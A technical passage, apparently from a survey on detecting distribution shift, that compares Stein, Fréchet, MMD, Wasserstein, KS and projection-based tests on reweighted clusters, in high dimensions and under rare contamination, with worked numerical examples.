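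*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) gives an early description of this weakness. It notes that score matching, which fits models by minimising the Fisher divergence, cannot distinguish between different weightings of disconnected clusters. Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) named the problem in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*. In one of their examples, a cluster with 99.9% of the reference distribution disappears, but the Fisher divergence averaged over production is only 0.0000016. Zhang and colleagues prove that the divergence is exactly zero for any reweighting if the density between the clusters is zero. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) shows the same effect for counts, using two well-separated Poisson distributions.

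### Stein discrepancies

A Stein discrepancy compares a sample with a model and needs only the model's score, s_p. For any smooth function f that approaches zero in the tails, the average of s_p(x)f(x) + f′(x) over the reference distribution is zero. The Stein discrepancy is the largest average of this expression over the production inputs, for any f in a chosen class. The kernel Stein discrepancy takes f from a kernel's function space.

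Integration by parts shows that this average equals the average of (s_p(x) − s_q(x))f(x) over production, so it is small whenever the scores agree where the production inputs lie. Wenliang and Kanagawa prove that if the functions have a mean square of at most 1, the Stein discrepancy cannot exceed the square root of twice the Fisher divergence. This bound is 0.005 in the two-cluster example. They also tried two kernels at five bandwidths each, and the witness function was almost zero every time, so changing the bandwidth doesn't help.

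Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023), in *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, measured the test's power when the reference distribution had two equal normal clusters and all 1,000 production inputs came from one of them. Once the centres were about 6 standard deviations apart, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. They also proved that, as the clusters move apart, the power stays at that level unless the sample size grows roughly exponentially with the square of the distance.

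These tests also need a model of the reference density. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) presents them as tests of models with an unknown normalising constant, but a shift detector usually has only a reference sample and must first fit a density to it. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (2025) lists two detectors that do this and then apply a Fisher-divergence test, one using a multivariate normal distribution and the other a deep neural network.

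A crude model can detect this change better than an accurate one. If a detector fits a single normal distribution to each sample in the two-cluster example, the fitted mean moves from 3 to −3 and the variance stays at 17. The Fisher divergence between the fitted distributions is ½ × (6/17)² = 0.06, about 6,000 times the true value. A model that fitted both clusters accurately would give a divergence close to the true value, so the detector would miss the change.

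### Filling or crossing the gap

One remedy is to mix both distributions with the same broad distribution, which fills the gap between clusters. Zhang and colleagues take half of each mixture from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. This raises the Fisher divergence in the two-cluster example from 0.00001 to about 0.04, because the point where the broad distribution's density exceeds a cluster's now depends on that cluster's share. They also trained a neural network to estimate a density with four clusters, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and estimated densities was 3.52 with the ordinary Fisher divergence and 0.17 with the mixture version.

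Mixing doesn't suit a Stein test on a model with an unknown normalising constant, because the mixture's score depends on that constant. Liu and colleagues instead move production inputs between clusters at random, using a rule that leaves the reference distribution unchanged. If nothing has shifted, the moves don't change the distribution of the inputs, so the false alarm rate stays correct. If the clusters' shares are wrong, the moves distort the clusters' shapes, which the Stein test can detect. The jump length must differ slightly from the distance between the clusters, because otherwise the moved inputs land exactly on the other cluster and don't change its shape. In one experiment on two clusters 6 apart, the moves raised power from about 5% to almost 100% when the shares were clearly wrong. But the method must first locate every cluster, which is difficult with many variables, and it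 works best on clusters with elliptical contours.

Wenliang and Kanagawa suggest, as a heuristic, adding noise to the production sample and flattening the reference density to match. This makes lost clusters easier to detect, but it cannot distinguish two normal distributions that differ only in variance, so they recommend it only after an ordinary Stein test.

A simpler remedy is to find the clusters in the reference sample and count how many production inputs fall into each. This adapts a suggestion in *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* to fit a separate model to each cluster and weight the models by the number of inputs. With the two clusters as bins, the PSI in the example is 1.66, far above the usual upper limit of 0.25. Inputs that fall in a gap between clusters need their own bin, or the detector will assign them to an existing cluster.

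### Diffusion-based losses

Adding noise to both distributions widens the clusters until they overlap. In the two-cluster example, noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the Fisher divergence to about 0.02. However, *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that at any fixed noise level, the score can again become less sensitive to the clusters' shares if the clusters are farther apart.

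Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, learn scores at many noise levels. Apart from a constant, their training loss is a weighted average of Fisher divergences across those levels. *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer, 2026) studies how accurately such a loss recovers the shares of two normal clusters. The paper's error bound for ordinary score matching gets worse as the clusters move apart, but its bound for the diffusion-based loss does not if enough noise is added.

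Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, tested this by training a diffusion model on handwritten ones and eights, 40% of them ones. The share of ones among the generated digits was within 1% of the correct value. When they changed the noise levels so that the loss was a tenth as sensitive to the shares, the error rose to 31%, although the digits looked about as good as before.

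OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, study models that learn from scores and output a log density, up to a constant, at each noise level. Even with added noise, such a model can learn the wrong relative heights for its clusters, because at low noise the scores hardly depend on each cluster's share of the data. The paper adds a second task, identifying the noise level of a given input. The correct answer depends on the densities themselves, and the paper proves that only the true densities minimise the combined loss.

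These three 2026 papers are about fitting models. They suggest that a score-based shift detector should compare scores at several noise levels, but they don't measure the power of such a test.

### The Fréchet distance

People who evaluate image generators often use the Fréchet distance. It summarises each sample by its mean vector m and covariance matrix C, and computes the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with those values:

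|m_p − m_q|² + trace(C_p + C_q − 2(C_p C_q)^½).

For one variable, this keeps the mean and standard deviation terms of the squared Wasserstein-2 distance but omits the shape term. It is therefore exactly zero for shift C, whose mean and variance match those of the reference.

In the two-cluster example, the Fréchet distance is 36 because the mean moves by 6. With more clusters, a large reweighting can leave it at zero. Suppose four clusters of equal width lie at −15, −5, 5 and 15, and each holds 25% of the reference inputs. If the shares change to 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%, a fifth of the inputs move to a different cluster and the KS gap is 0.10, but the Fréchet distance is zero because the mean and variance stay the same.

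The best-known version, the Fréchet inception distance, applies the formula to features from the Inception image classifier. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, warn that it can miss differences that a normal approximation doesn't capture. They consider MMD on such features easier to interpret because it has a proper significance test. The shifts MMD can detect still depend on the kernel. A cubic polynomial kernel compares only the first three moments, so it would detect the four-cluster change but not shift C.

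### Dropped and collapsed clusters in image generators

Generative adversarial networks, the leading image generators of the late 2010s, often failed to produce some kinds of image. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, tested which measures would reveal this. They took two separate samples of 2,000 real photographs, of faces in one experiment and bedrooms in another, and divided the full training set into 50 clusters. They then damaged the second sample in two ways:

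- To simulate mode dropping, they removed whole clusters and filled the places with photographs from the remaining clusters.
- To simulate mode collapse, they replaced every photograph in a cluster with the cluster's average image.

The distance-based measures were computed both on pixels and on features from a neural network trained to classify photographs. MMD, the Wasserstein distance, the Fréchet distance and a nearest-neighbour test all rose as clusters disappeared. The Inception Score and the related Mode Score hardly changed, even when almost all the clusters had gone. The Inception Score does not use the real photographs, and both scores rely on a classifier's categories, which did not suit faces or bedrooms.

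For mode collapse, the representation mattered more. All the measures responded correctly on the learned features. On pixels, the Wasserstein distance fell as more clusters collapsed, so a damaged sample measured as closer to the first sample than undamaged photographs did. This is probably because an average image is closer to the members of its cluster than they are to each other. In a round cluster with many variables, two members are about 1.4 times as far apart as either is from the centre. One part of the nearest-neighbour test, the share of real photographs whose nearest neighbour is in their own sample, also moved the wrong way.

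Learned features also made the measures insensitive to translations of up to four pixels and rotations of up to 15 degrees. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage for judging image generators. It could be a drawback for a shift detector, since a small rotation might mean that someone has knocked the camera. The experiments report the values of the measures without alarm thresholds, so they show whether a measure moves in the right direction but not how often a test would detect a lost cluster. Benchmarks of shift detectors also remove whole classes, and they do measure detection rates.

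Later work is more critical of single-number measures. Dennehy and colleagues cite critiques from 2023 and 2025 arguing that existing measures may not reliably detect missing clusters. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a single number can hide a local difference, and recommend examining the density ratios that a classifier estimates. In a shift detector, reference inputs with a ratio near zero would belong to a lost cluster, and production inputs with a very high ratio would belong to a new one. After a reweighting, the ratio would be nearly constant within each cluster, as with the ratios of 4 and 1/4 in the two-cluster example.

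## Many variables at once: how power falls with dimension

A detector usually monitors several variables at once, such as a classifier's ten outputs, 32 principal components or the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image. The number of variables is the dimension of the data, d. Variables that have not changed add noise to the comparison, so the same shift becomes harder to detect as d grows.

### Fair alternatives

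Kernel and distance-based tests long had a reputation for escaping this problem, partly because Gretton and colleagues proved that the error in estimating MMD from n inputs shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that this reputation is wrong. They add that power in a simulation can rise, fall or stay level as the dimension grows, depending on how the experimenter changes the shift with it.

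Suppose the reference distribution is standard normal in every variable. An experimenter could move only the first variable's mean by 1, or move every mean by 1, in which case each added variable brings new evidence of the shift. Gretton and colleagues moved every mean in one paper, without justifying the choice, and found that dimension hardly affected power. In another paper that year, Gretton and entirely different co-authors moved only one mean, also without giving a reason, and power fell quickly as dimension grew.

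Reddi and colleagues propose that a fair series of alternatives should keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant as the dimension grows, because that divergence determines how hard it is to tell two known distributions apart. For two normal distributions whose variables are independent with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between the means. Moving the mean of one variable by 1 meets their condition, since the divergence is 0.5 in any dimension. If all the means of 100 variables move by 1, the divergence is 50, and the two distributions are much easier to tell apart.

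They then simulated several fair alternatives with bandwidths from far below the median distance to far above it. They shifted the mean of one variable in normal data, did the same in heavier-tailed Laplace data, and in another series raised the variance of one variable from 1 to 4. Power fell with dimension in every series and at every bandwidth. The median distance was the best bandwidth for the normal mean shift, but much wider bandwidths did better on the Laplace data.

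### Shift A among unchanged variables

Shift A, which moves the mean of a standard normal variable from 0 to 0.05, shows how large the loss of power can be. Suppose it affects one variable, and the detector also monitors d − 1 independent variables that have not changed. Each sample has 10,000 inputs. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.00125 whatever the value of d.

With a wide kernel, MMD compares the two mean vectors. Its statistic is proportional to the sum, over all variables, of the squared difference in means, measured in standard errors. The shift adds 3.5², or 12.5, to this sum. If nothing has shifted, the sum has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the size of the shift relative to the noise is

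12.5 / √(2d),

which is 8.8 for one variable, 2.8 for ten, 0.88 for 100 and 0.28 for 1,000. The power of the test falls from 94% to 66%, 22% and 9%. To get back to 94% with 100 variables, the detector would need about 44,000 inputs in each sample.

This is a polynomial loss, because the signal falls as a power of d. A poor bandwidth makes the MMD itself shrink far faster. Suppose one mean moves by a full standard deviation and the bandwidth stays at h = 1. A formula by Reddi and colleagues then gives a squared MMD of 0.17 for one variable and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for 100. If the bandwidth instead grows in proportion to √d, as the median distance does, they show that

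MMD² ≈ (shift in standard deviations)² / ((d + 2)e),

where e is 2.718. This gives 0.0036 for 100 variables and 0.00037 for 1,000.

Power depends on the ratio of the squared MMD to the standard deviation of its estimate. Both shrink as the dimension d grows, so a shrinking MMD alone does not prove that power falls. For a shift in the mean, however, the squared MMD falls like 1/d and the standard deviation only like 1/√d, so the ratio falls like 1/√d, as in the formula for shift A.

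No test can avoid this loss if it has to allow for a shift in any direction. In *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015) prove that when two distributions differ only in their means, Gaussian MMD and energy distance have the same power in high dimensions as tests designed for means alone. If the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, that power is the best possible in the worst case. The power of Gaussian MMD also does not depend on its bandwidth, as long as the bandwidth is larger than the median distance.

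The alternatives of Reddi and colleagues are therefore fair only in a limited sense, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how hard the problem is for someone who knows both distributions. An analyst who knew which variable would move could test that variable alone and detect shift A 94% of the time in any dimension. A detector's operator usually doesn't know which variable will move, and having to search over directions reduces power.

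Tests that use the correlations between variables can lose even more power. Hotelling's test, the classical comparison of mean vectors, needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 1996 proof that the test's power falls to its significance level as the number of variables approaches the number of inputs, because the samples contain too little data to estimate that matrix.

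### Why distances concentrate

In high dimensions, kernel tests can have much less power than the best possible test to detect differences other than a change in means, because the distances between pairs of points become nearly equal.

The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d terms, one for each variable. For independent standard normal variables, it averages 2d with a standard deviation of 2√(2d). The distance itself averages 1.13 with one variable, with a standard deviation of 0.85. It averages about 14.1 with 100 variables and about 141 with 10,000, but its standard deviation is close to 1 for both. The standard deviation is therefore about 76% of the average distance with one variable, 7% with 100 and 0.7% with 10,000.

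Over such a narrow range, any smooth kernel is almost linear in squared distance, so it compares only means, as a very wide kernel does.

The MMD can also detect a change in total variance, the sum of the variances of all the variables, because it changes the typical distances. Suppose every standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. The squared distance per variable then averages 2 within the reference sample, 2.42 within the production sample and 2.21 between them. Because the kernel is convex, the average of its values at 2 and 2.42 is higher than its value at 2.21, so the MMD is positive. But if half the variances rise by 0.21 and the other half fall by 0.21, all three averages are 2 and this signal disappears.

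Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, formalize this argument in a theorem about how fast the total number of inputs, N, grows relative to the dimension. The theorem covers energy distance, as well as MMD with Gaussian, Laplace and similar kernels if the bandwidth grows at the same rate as the median distance. The last two columns give each limit for 32 and 3,072 variables.

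| N grows more slowly than | Differences the test can detect | d = 32 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √d | means and total variance | 6 | 55 |
| d^1.5 | means, variances and correlations | 180 | 170,000 |
| d^3.5 | the first four moments | 190,000 | 1.6 × 10¹² |

If the distributions agree on everything in the second column, the test's power stays close to its significance level. The theorem gives growth rates without constant factors, so the numbers are only rough, but they suggest how much a detector can gain by reducing the dimension first.

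The theorem also assumes that each input is a linear combination of independent components and that the variance does not grow with d in any direction. The second assumption excludes data in which every pair of variables has the same correlation. Photographs probably violate it too, because a change in lighting moves most pixels together. Distances between photographs then vary more than the theorem assumes, and the data behave as if they had fewer variables.

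### What larger samples add

Once N exceeds √d, the test can start to detect changes in individual variances and correlations. Yan and Zhang simulated 800 standard normal variables that were independent in the reference distribution. In production, neighbouring variables had a correlation of 0.7, and variables further apart in the list were less correlated. Their formula gives the MMD test a power of about 9% with 28 inputs in each sample, 26% with 100 and 63% with 200, and their simulation results closely matched the formula.

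A test designed for this change would need only one production input. It could multiply each variable by its neighbour and average the 799 products. When the variables are independent, this average is close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.035. In production it is about 0.7.

The choice of kernel matters for such changes, although it hardly matters for a change in means. In a similar experiment, Yan and Zhang set the Gaussian bandwidth to about half the median distance. The Gaussian kernel had the highest power, followed by the Laplace kernel and then the energy distance. By their formula, the energy distance has only a quarter of the Gaussian kernel's signal here. With the bandwidth at the full median distance, the two would have the same signal, so using the median rule would lose most of the Gaussian kernel's advantage.

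Detecting differences in shape requires even more data. In another simulation, each of 50 variables had a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 in the reference sample, and a Poisson distribution with the same mean and variance in production. A Poisson variable takes only whole-number values, so anyone who looked at a single production input would notice the change. Yet the MMD test's power stayed close to its significance level until the sample size approached 50^1.5, or about 350.

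KS tests on the separate variables would do much better on this shift. The gap between the normal and Poisson cumulative distribution functions reaches 0.24. With 350 inputs in each sample, the KS threshold is about 0.15 even after correcting for testing 50 variables, so these tests would almost always detect the change.

Yan and Zhang's limits apply to shifts of moderate size, but a large enough difference in means or total variance is detectable at any sample size. Yan and Zhang also show that when nothing has shifted, the MMD statistic divided by its estimated standard deviation is approximately standard normal in high dimensions, whatever the ratio of inputs to variables. A detector can therefore take its threshold from a standard normal table instead of running a permutation test.

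### Fast estimates and weak tests

Estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge very slowly in high dimensions. If two samples of n inputs each come from the same continuous distribution over d variables, with d greater than two, the distance between them shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving it takes 2^d times as many inputs, or about 1,000 times as many with ten variables and 10³⁰ with 100. The MMD between two such samples shrinks like 1/√n, as does the square root of their energy distance, so halving either takes four times as many inputs in any dimension.

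With many variables, the Wasserstein distance between two samples can be much larger than the distance between their distributions, even at realistic sample sizes. Suppose the reference distribution has 100 independent standard normal variables, and the reference and production samples have 10,000 inputs each. Even without a shift, the closest reference input to a typical production input is about 11 units away. The Wasserstein distance moves every production input to some reference input, so it is at least about 11. If the mean of one variable shifts by one standard deviation, the true Wasserstein distance between the distributions is only 1. A permutation test accounts for the baseline of 11, but it still has to detect a small change in a large number.

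But a dimension-free rate of convergence does not make MMD or energy distance a powerful test. Power depends on how large the true distance is relative to the estimation error. The error depends on n, but the true distance shrinks as variables are added. An estimate of MMD can be accurate to 0.01 for any number of variables, but if the true value is 0.001, the estimate doesn't show whether the distributions differ.

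Reddi and colleagues trace the confusion to a familiar problem, the mean of a normal distribution. Testing whether the mean is zero takes less data than estimating it accurately, and many people assumed the same was true of MMD. Reddi and colleagues found a similar mistake in work on distance correlation, a relative of energy distance that measures dependence between variables. Its usual estimate tends to 1 in high dimensions even when the variables are independent. Other researchers corrected this bias so that the estimate goes to zero, but when Reddi and colleagues ran simulations, the corrected version had no more power than the original.

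### Slices and separate variables

A detector can avoid the slow convergence of the Wasserstein distance by comparing the samples one direction at a time. To compute the sliced Wasserstein distance, it projects all the inputs onto many random directions, computes the one-dimensional distance along each, and averages the results. The same method works for the KS statistic.

Each slice contains only part of a shift. If the mean moves by 1 in a space of 100 variables, it moves by about 0.08 on average along a random direction. Averaging over many slices also reduces the noise, so the loss of power is smaller than this number suggests, but slicing doesn't eliminate it. If a sliced test averaged the squared difference in means over all directions, it would measure the squared distance between the mean vectors divided by the number of variables. This would make it the same as a wide-kernel MMD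 test, which has a power of 22% on shift A among 100 variables.

Another option is to test each variable separately and raise an alarm if any test detects a change. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the user can again divide the level by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). The table compares this method with wide-kernel MMD for a mean shift of total length 0.05, using 10,000 inputs in each sample. In one column, the whole shift falls on a single variable, as in shift A. In the last column, it is spread evenly over all d variables, so each moves by 0.05/√d.

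| Variables | Wide-kernel MMD, either case | Separate tests, one variable moves | Separate tests, all variables move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 10 | 66% | 78% | 37% |
| 100 | 22% | 54% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 34% | 5% |

Separate tests do better than MMD when the shift affects few variables and worse when it is spread thinly over many. This doesn't contradict the optimality result of Ramdas and colleagues, which concerns the worst case over all directions.

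The correction can also reduce power unnecessarily when variables are correlated. In the extreme case where 100 monitored variables are all copies of the same one, the correction raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors, although there is only one variable to test. If the mean of that variable moves as in shift A, the power falls from 94% to 52%. A permutation test that uses the largest difference in any variable as its statistic would avoid this loss, because all the copies exceed the threshold together and the test would set it at 1.96.

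Testing each variable separately cannot detect a change that affects only the relation between variables. Suppose a roadside camera records temperature and brightness, each standard normal after rescaling, and a fault reduces the correlation between them from 0.8 to zero. Each variable keeps its distribution, so a test on either one alone raises alarms only at its false-alarm rate. Projecting the data onto the diagonal reveals the change, because the variance in that direction falls from 1.8 to 1.

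### Power studies in two and five dimensions

*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* uses simulations to compare tests across many kinds of change. It includes 50 two-sample cases with continuous data in two or five variables, with 200 inputs in each sample. It sets the size of each difference so that the best test would detect it about 80% to 90% of the time at the 5% level.

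The study's MMD test combines ten bandwidths. The Aslan-Zech and Baringhaus-Franz tests resemble energy distance, but the first uses the logarithm of each distance and the second uses the square root. The nearest-neighbour test counts how many of an input's five nearest neighbours come from its own sample. The table gives the average power of some of the tests.

| Test | Two variables | Five variables |
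|---|---|---|
| MMD | 90% | 82% |
| Aslan-Zech | 87% | 74% |
| Baringhaus-Franz | 77% | 67% |
| Anderson-Darling | 66% | 57% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 63% | 54% |
| KS | 54% | 54% |
| Biswas-Ghosh | 28% | 38% |

MMD had the highest average with both two and five variables. Its power was at least 90% of the best test's power in 91% of the cases with two variables and 75% of those with five. Its average fell from 90% to 82%, but the cases and the sizes of the differences also changed, so the fall can't be attributed to dimension alone.

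In half of the two-variable cases, only the relation between the variables changed, and each variable kept the same distribution in both samples. MMD's average power was 92% in those cases and 88% in the cases where the individual distributions changed. A chi-square test on a five-by-five grid averaged 88% and 70%, respectively. A similar grid in five variables would have 3,125 bins for 200 inputs, so the study uses this test only in two dimensions.

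The full KS test also becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With one variable, a program only has to check the gap between the curves at the data points. With more variables, the largest gap can occur at any combination of the data's coordinates. In five dimensions, 200 inputs give 200⁵, or 320 billion, combinations.

No test was reliable in every case, so the study recommends running a few together and correcting for the number of tests. It looked for the smallest set that contained a good test for every case. With five variables, that set was MMD, the nearest-neighbour test and the Biswas-Ghosh test. For two variables, the study recommends MMD, Aslan-Zech and Biswas-Ghosh.

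The Biswas-Ghosh test is in both sets even though it has the lowest average power of any test in the table. It might detect changes that the others miss because it uses each within-sample average separately. Energy distance combines the between-sample and within-sample averages into a single difference, while the Biswas-Ghosh test subtracts the between-sample average from each within-sample average, squares the two results and adds them.

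Suppose there are 100 independent normal variables, and every standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.1. The average distance is about 14.11 within the reference sample, 15.52 within the production sample and 14.83 between them. The energy distance is only 0.03, because one sample's distances lie below the between-sample average by almost as much as the other's lie above it. The two differences in the Biswas-Ghosh test are −0.72 and 0.69, and squaring prevents them from cancelling. With 200 inputs in each sample, the energy distance is about 3.4 times its standard deviation under no shift, whereas each of the two differences is about 14 times its own. (The study's version takes the square root of every distance first, which leaves the pattern unchanged.)

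### Projection-based tests in 20 dimensions

*Refereeing the Referees* (Grossi, Letizia and Torre, 2024) compares tests on larger problems, to find ways of checking generative models in particle physics that need little computation. Its artificial data have 5, 20 or 100 variables, and either form several normal clusters or follow a single normal distribution with correlated variables.

They gradually increased each change until a test's average statistic crossed its 5% threshold. To change the means, they shifted every variable by a random amount of at most ε. To change the spread, they increased every standard deviation by a random factor of at most 1 + ε. To weaken correlations, they shuffled a share ε of each variable's values among the inputs, which leaves each variable's distribution intact. For noise, they added a random value with standard deviation ε to every number.

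The table shows the smallest detectable ε with 20 variables and 50,000 inputs in each sample, so lower numbers are better. "Mean KS" is the KS statistic averaged over the variables. The MMD uses a polynomial kernel of degree four, which compares only the first four moments and has no bandwidth to tune.

| Data and change | Sliced Wasserstein | Sliced KS | Mean KS | Fréchet distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
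| Five clusters, means | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| Five clusters, spread | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Five clusters, correlations | 0.022 | 0.023 | over 1 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Single normal, means | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.060 |
| Single normal, spread | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| Single normal, correlations | 0.028 | 0.038 | over 1 | 0.005 | 0.031 |
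| Single normal, noise | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The mean KS test did not respond when correlations weakened. Its entries exceed 1 because Grossi and colleagues also changed the spread of the variables once shuffling had removed every correlation. The Fréchet distance, which compares covariance matrices directly, detected changes in correlation about three to six times smaller than the next best test could.

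On clustered data, the mean KS test was about ten times as sensitive to changes in means as most of the other tests, probably because some clusters are very narrow along particular variables. If a narrow cluster moves even slightly along such a variable, a large gap opens between that variable's two cumulative distribution functions. A random slice mixes all 20 variables, which blurs the cluster. The mean KS test's advantage would probably shrink if the narrow directions were not aligned with the variables.

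The projection-based tests were also much faster than MMD. To set the thresholds for the clustered data, Grossi and colleagues computed each statistic for 10,000 pairs of unshifted samples, which took 155 seconds for the mean KS test, 338 for sliced Wasserstein, 509 for sliced KS and 13,860 for MMD. The results don't show how a Gaussian kernel with a well-chosen bandwidth would compare.

All five tests were far from the best possible result. A likelihood-ratio test given both distributions could detect a change in the clusters' means with ε as small as 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest ε the mean KS test could detect.

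### Learning where to look

A detector can also use part of the data to find a direction in which the samples differ, then test that direction on the rest. For shift A among 100 variables, a simple version picks the variable whose means differ most in one half of the data, then compares that variable's means in the other half. It picks the right variable about 41% of the time. It raises an alarm about 36% of the time, compared with 22% for wide-kernel MMD and 54% for separate tests on all the data.

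This approach is more useful if the difference involves several variables together or a change in shape. Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, start from the observation that two high-dimensional distributions often differ clearly in some low-dimensional projection. Their test has four steps:

1. Split both samples into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, find the k directions in which the Wasserstein distance between the projected samples is largest.
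3. Train a neural network to approximate the witness function on those k projected variables.
4. On the test part, compare the network's average output for the two samples.

Because the test part is not used in training, the difference in averages is approximately normal when nothing has shifted, so its threshold comes from a table. Hu and Lin repeat the procedure for several values of k and use the largest standardised result. They found it better to learn the directions first and then the witness function, because training both together often gave poor power.

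The number of projected variables, k, now largely determines how fast the test improves with more data. Hu and Lin prove that the test can detect distances above a threshold whose main term shrinks like n^(−1/(k + 2)), apart from logarithmic factors. With k = 1, halving that term takes eight times as many inputs, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ times for the ordinary Wasserstein distance between samples of 100 variables. The dimension d still matters, because the threshold also contains a factor of √d for the search over directions. If the difference involves only a few variables, restricting the search to directions that use few variables can reduce this factor.

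Hu and Lin report that the power of the existing methods in their simulations also fell quickly as the dimension grew. They attribute this partly to the fact that these methods, including earlier tests that learn a kernel or a witness function, were not designed for high-dimensional data. In their own test, using more directions (a larger k) can capture more of the difference between the distributions, but it also makes the witness function harder to learn, which can reduce power.

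## Rare inputs: how small a fraction each statistic can detect

Some shifts leave almost every input unchanged. Suppose one in every 1,000 roadside photographs now shows a kind of vehicle absent from the training data. Because the other 999 look the same as before, an average over the whole sample barely moves, even if the model fails on every picture of the new vehicle.

### The contamination model

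This is contamination, as in shift D. If the new source has density g and supplies a fraction ε of the production inputs, the production density is

q(x) = (1 − ε) p(x) + ε g(x).

Under this model, the average of any function changes by exactly ε times the difference between its averages under g and p. An integral probability metric is the largest such change over a class of functions, so

D(q, p) = ε D(g, p).

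When a fraction ε of inputs comes from a new source, the KS distance and total variation cannot exceed ε, however much the new inputs differ from the old ones, because both distances are at most 1. MMD with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 1.42ε. The Wasserstein distance has no such limit, and is 8ε if the new source lies 8 units away.

The chi-square divergence behaves differently. The density ratio is 1 + ε(g(x)/p(x) − 1), which gives

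chi-square = ε² σ²,

where σ² is the chi-square divergence of the new source from the reference. Squaring ε makes a small fraction count for even less, but σ² can be enormous. For a standard normal reference and a normal cluster with standard deviation 1 centred at μ, it is exp(μ²) − 1. That is 1.7 for μ = 1, 8,102 for μ = 3 and about 6 × 10²⁷ for μ = 8.

A detector has to distinguish these values from sampling noise. For two samples of n inputs, the noise in both the KS statistic and the MMD is of order 1/√n. The shift contributes at most a small multiple of ε, so these tests can detect it only if ε is also at least of order 1/√n. With 10,000 inputs, 1/√n is 1%, or 100 inputs from the new source.

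### Shift D

In shift D, ε is 0.001 and the new source is a normal cluster centred at 8, so about ten of 10,000 production inputs come from it. The table also gives results for a cluster centred at 3, which overlaps the reference distribution's upper tail. The last row counts the production inputs above the largest reference input.

| Measure | Threshold or noise | Cluster at 8 | Cluster at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
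| KS gap | 0.0192 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| PSI, ten bins | 0.0034 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |
| MMD with h = 1, in standard deviations | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.018 between two reference samples | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| Difference in means, in standard errors | 1.96 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Difference in variances, in standard errors | 1.96 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Production inputs above every reference input | 5 | about 11 | about 3 |

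With the cluster at 8, the KS gap is 1/20 of its threshold, and the PSI is less than 1/300 of its threshold. At the customary PSI limit of 0.10, a detector with ten bins would not flag this new source until it supplied about an eighth of all inputs. The Wasserstein distance increases as the cluster moves farther away, but at 0.008 it is still less than half the distance between two unshifted samples.

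The tests in the upper rows have trouble detecting shift D even though it is not small. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(q, p) is 0.024 before binning, about 20 times that of shift A, which a comparison of means detects 94% of the time. The evidence for shift D lies in ten inputs, and these tests draw on all 10,000, so those ten have little effect on the result.

The variance is more sensitive because it squares each input's distance from the mean. An F-test, which assumes normal data, raises an alarm about 80% of the time, while a permutation test of the same difference does so about 60% of the time. The permutation test's rate is lower because randomly reassigning the inputs puts varying numbers of the cluster's extreme values in each sample, which makes the difference vary more by chance and raises the threshold for an alarm.

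Counting the extreme inputs works even better. If nothing has shifted, each of the largest inputs in the pooled data is equally likely to come from either sample, so the probability that the ten largest all come from production is about (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

With the cluster at 3, every measure in the table falls below its threshold. About 13 ordinary inputs in each sample already exceed 3, and the new source adds only five more.

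Whether a classifier two-sample test detects shift D can depend on its statistic. The best possible accuracy is 50.05%, only 0.1 standard errors above chance when half the data is held out. An ideal classifier's average scores on the two samples would differ by 2.2 standard errors, because the ideal score is close to 1 for the new inputs and almost exactly 0.5 for the others. However, the classifier would have to learn where the cluster is from about five training examples.

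### Limits of 1/√n and 1/n

More data helps some tests much more than others. The next table shows the smallest fraction of new inputs that each test detects 80% of the time when the cluster is at 8, with the number of new inputs in brackets. Both samples have the stated size, and the MMD has a bandwidth of 1. The test in the last row raises an alarm if at least five production inputs lie above every reference input.

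| Test | 10,000 inputs | 1,000,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| PSI, ten bins | 1.9% (190) | 0.19% (1,900) |
| KS | 1.8% (180) | 0.18% (1,800) |
| MMD | 1.4% (140) | 0.14% (1,400) |
| Means | 0.5% (50) | 0.05% (500) |
| Variances, F-test | 0.10% (10) | 0.009% (90) |
| Five highest inputs | 0.06% (6) | 0.0006% (6) |

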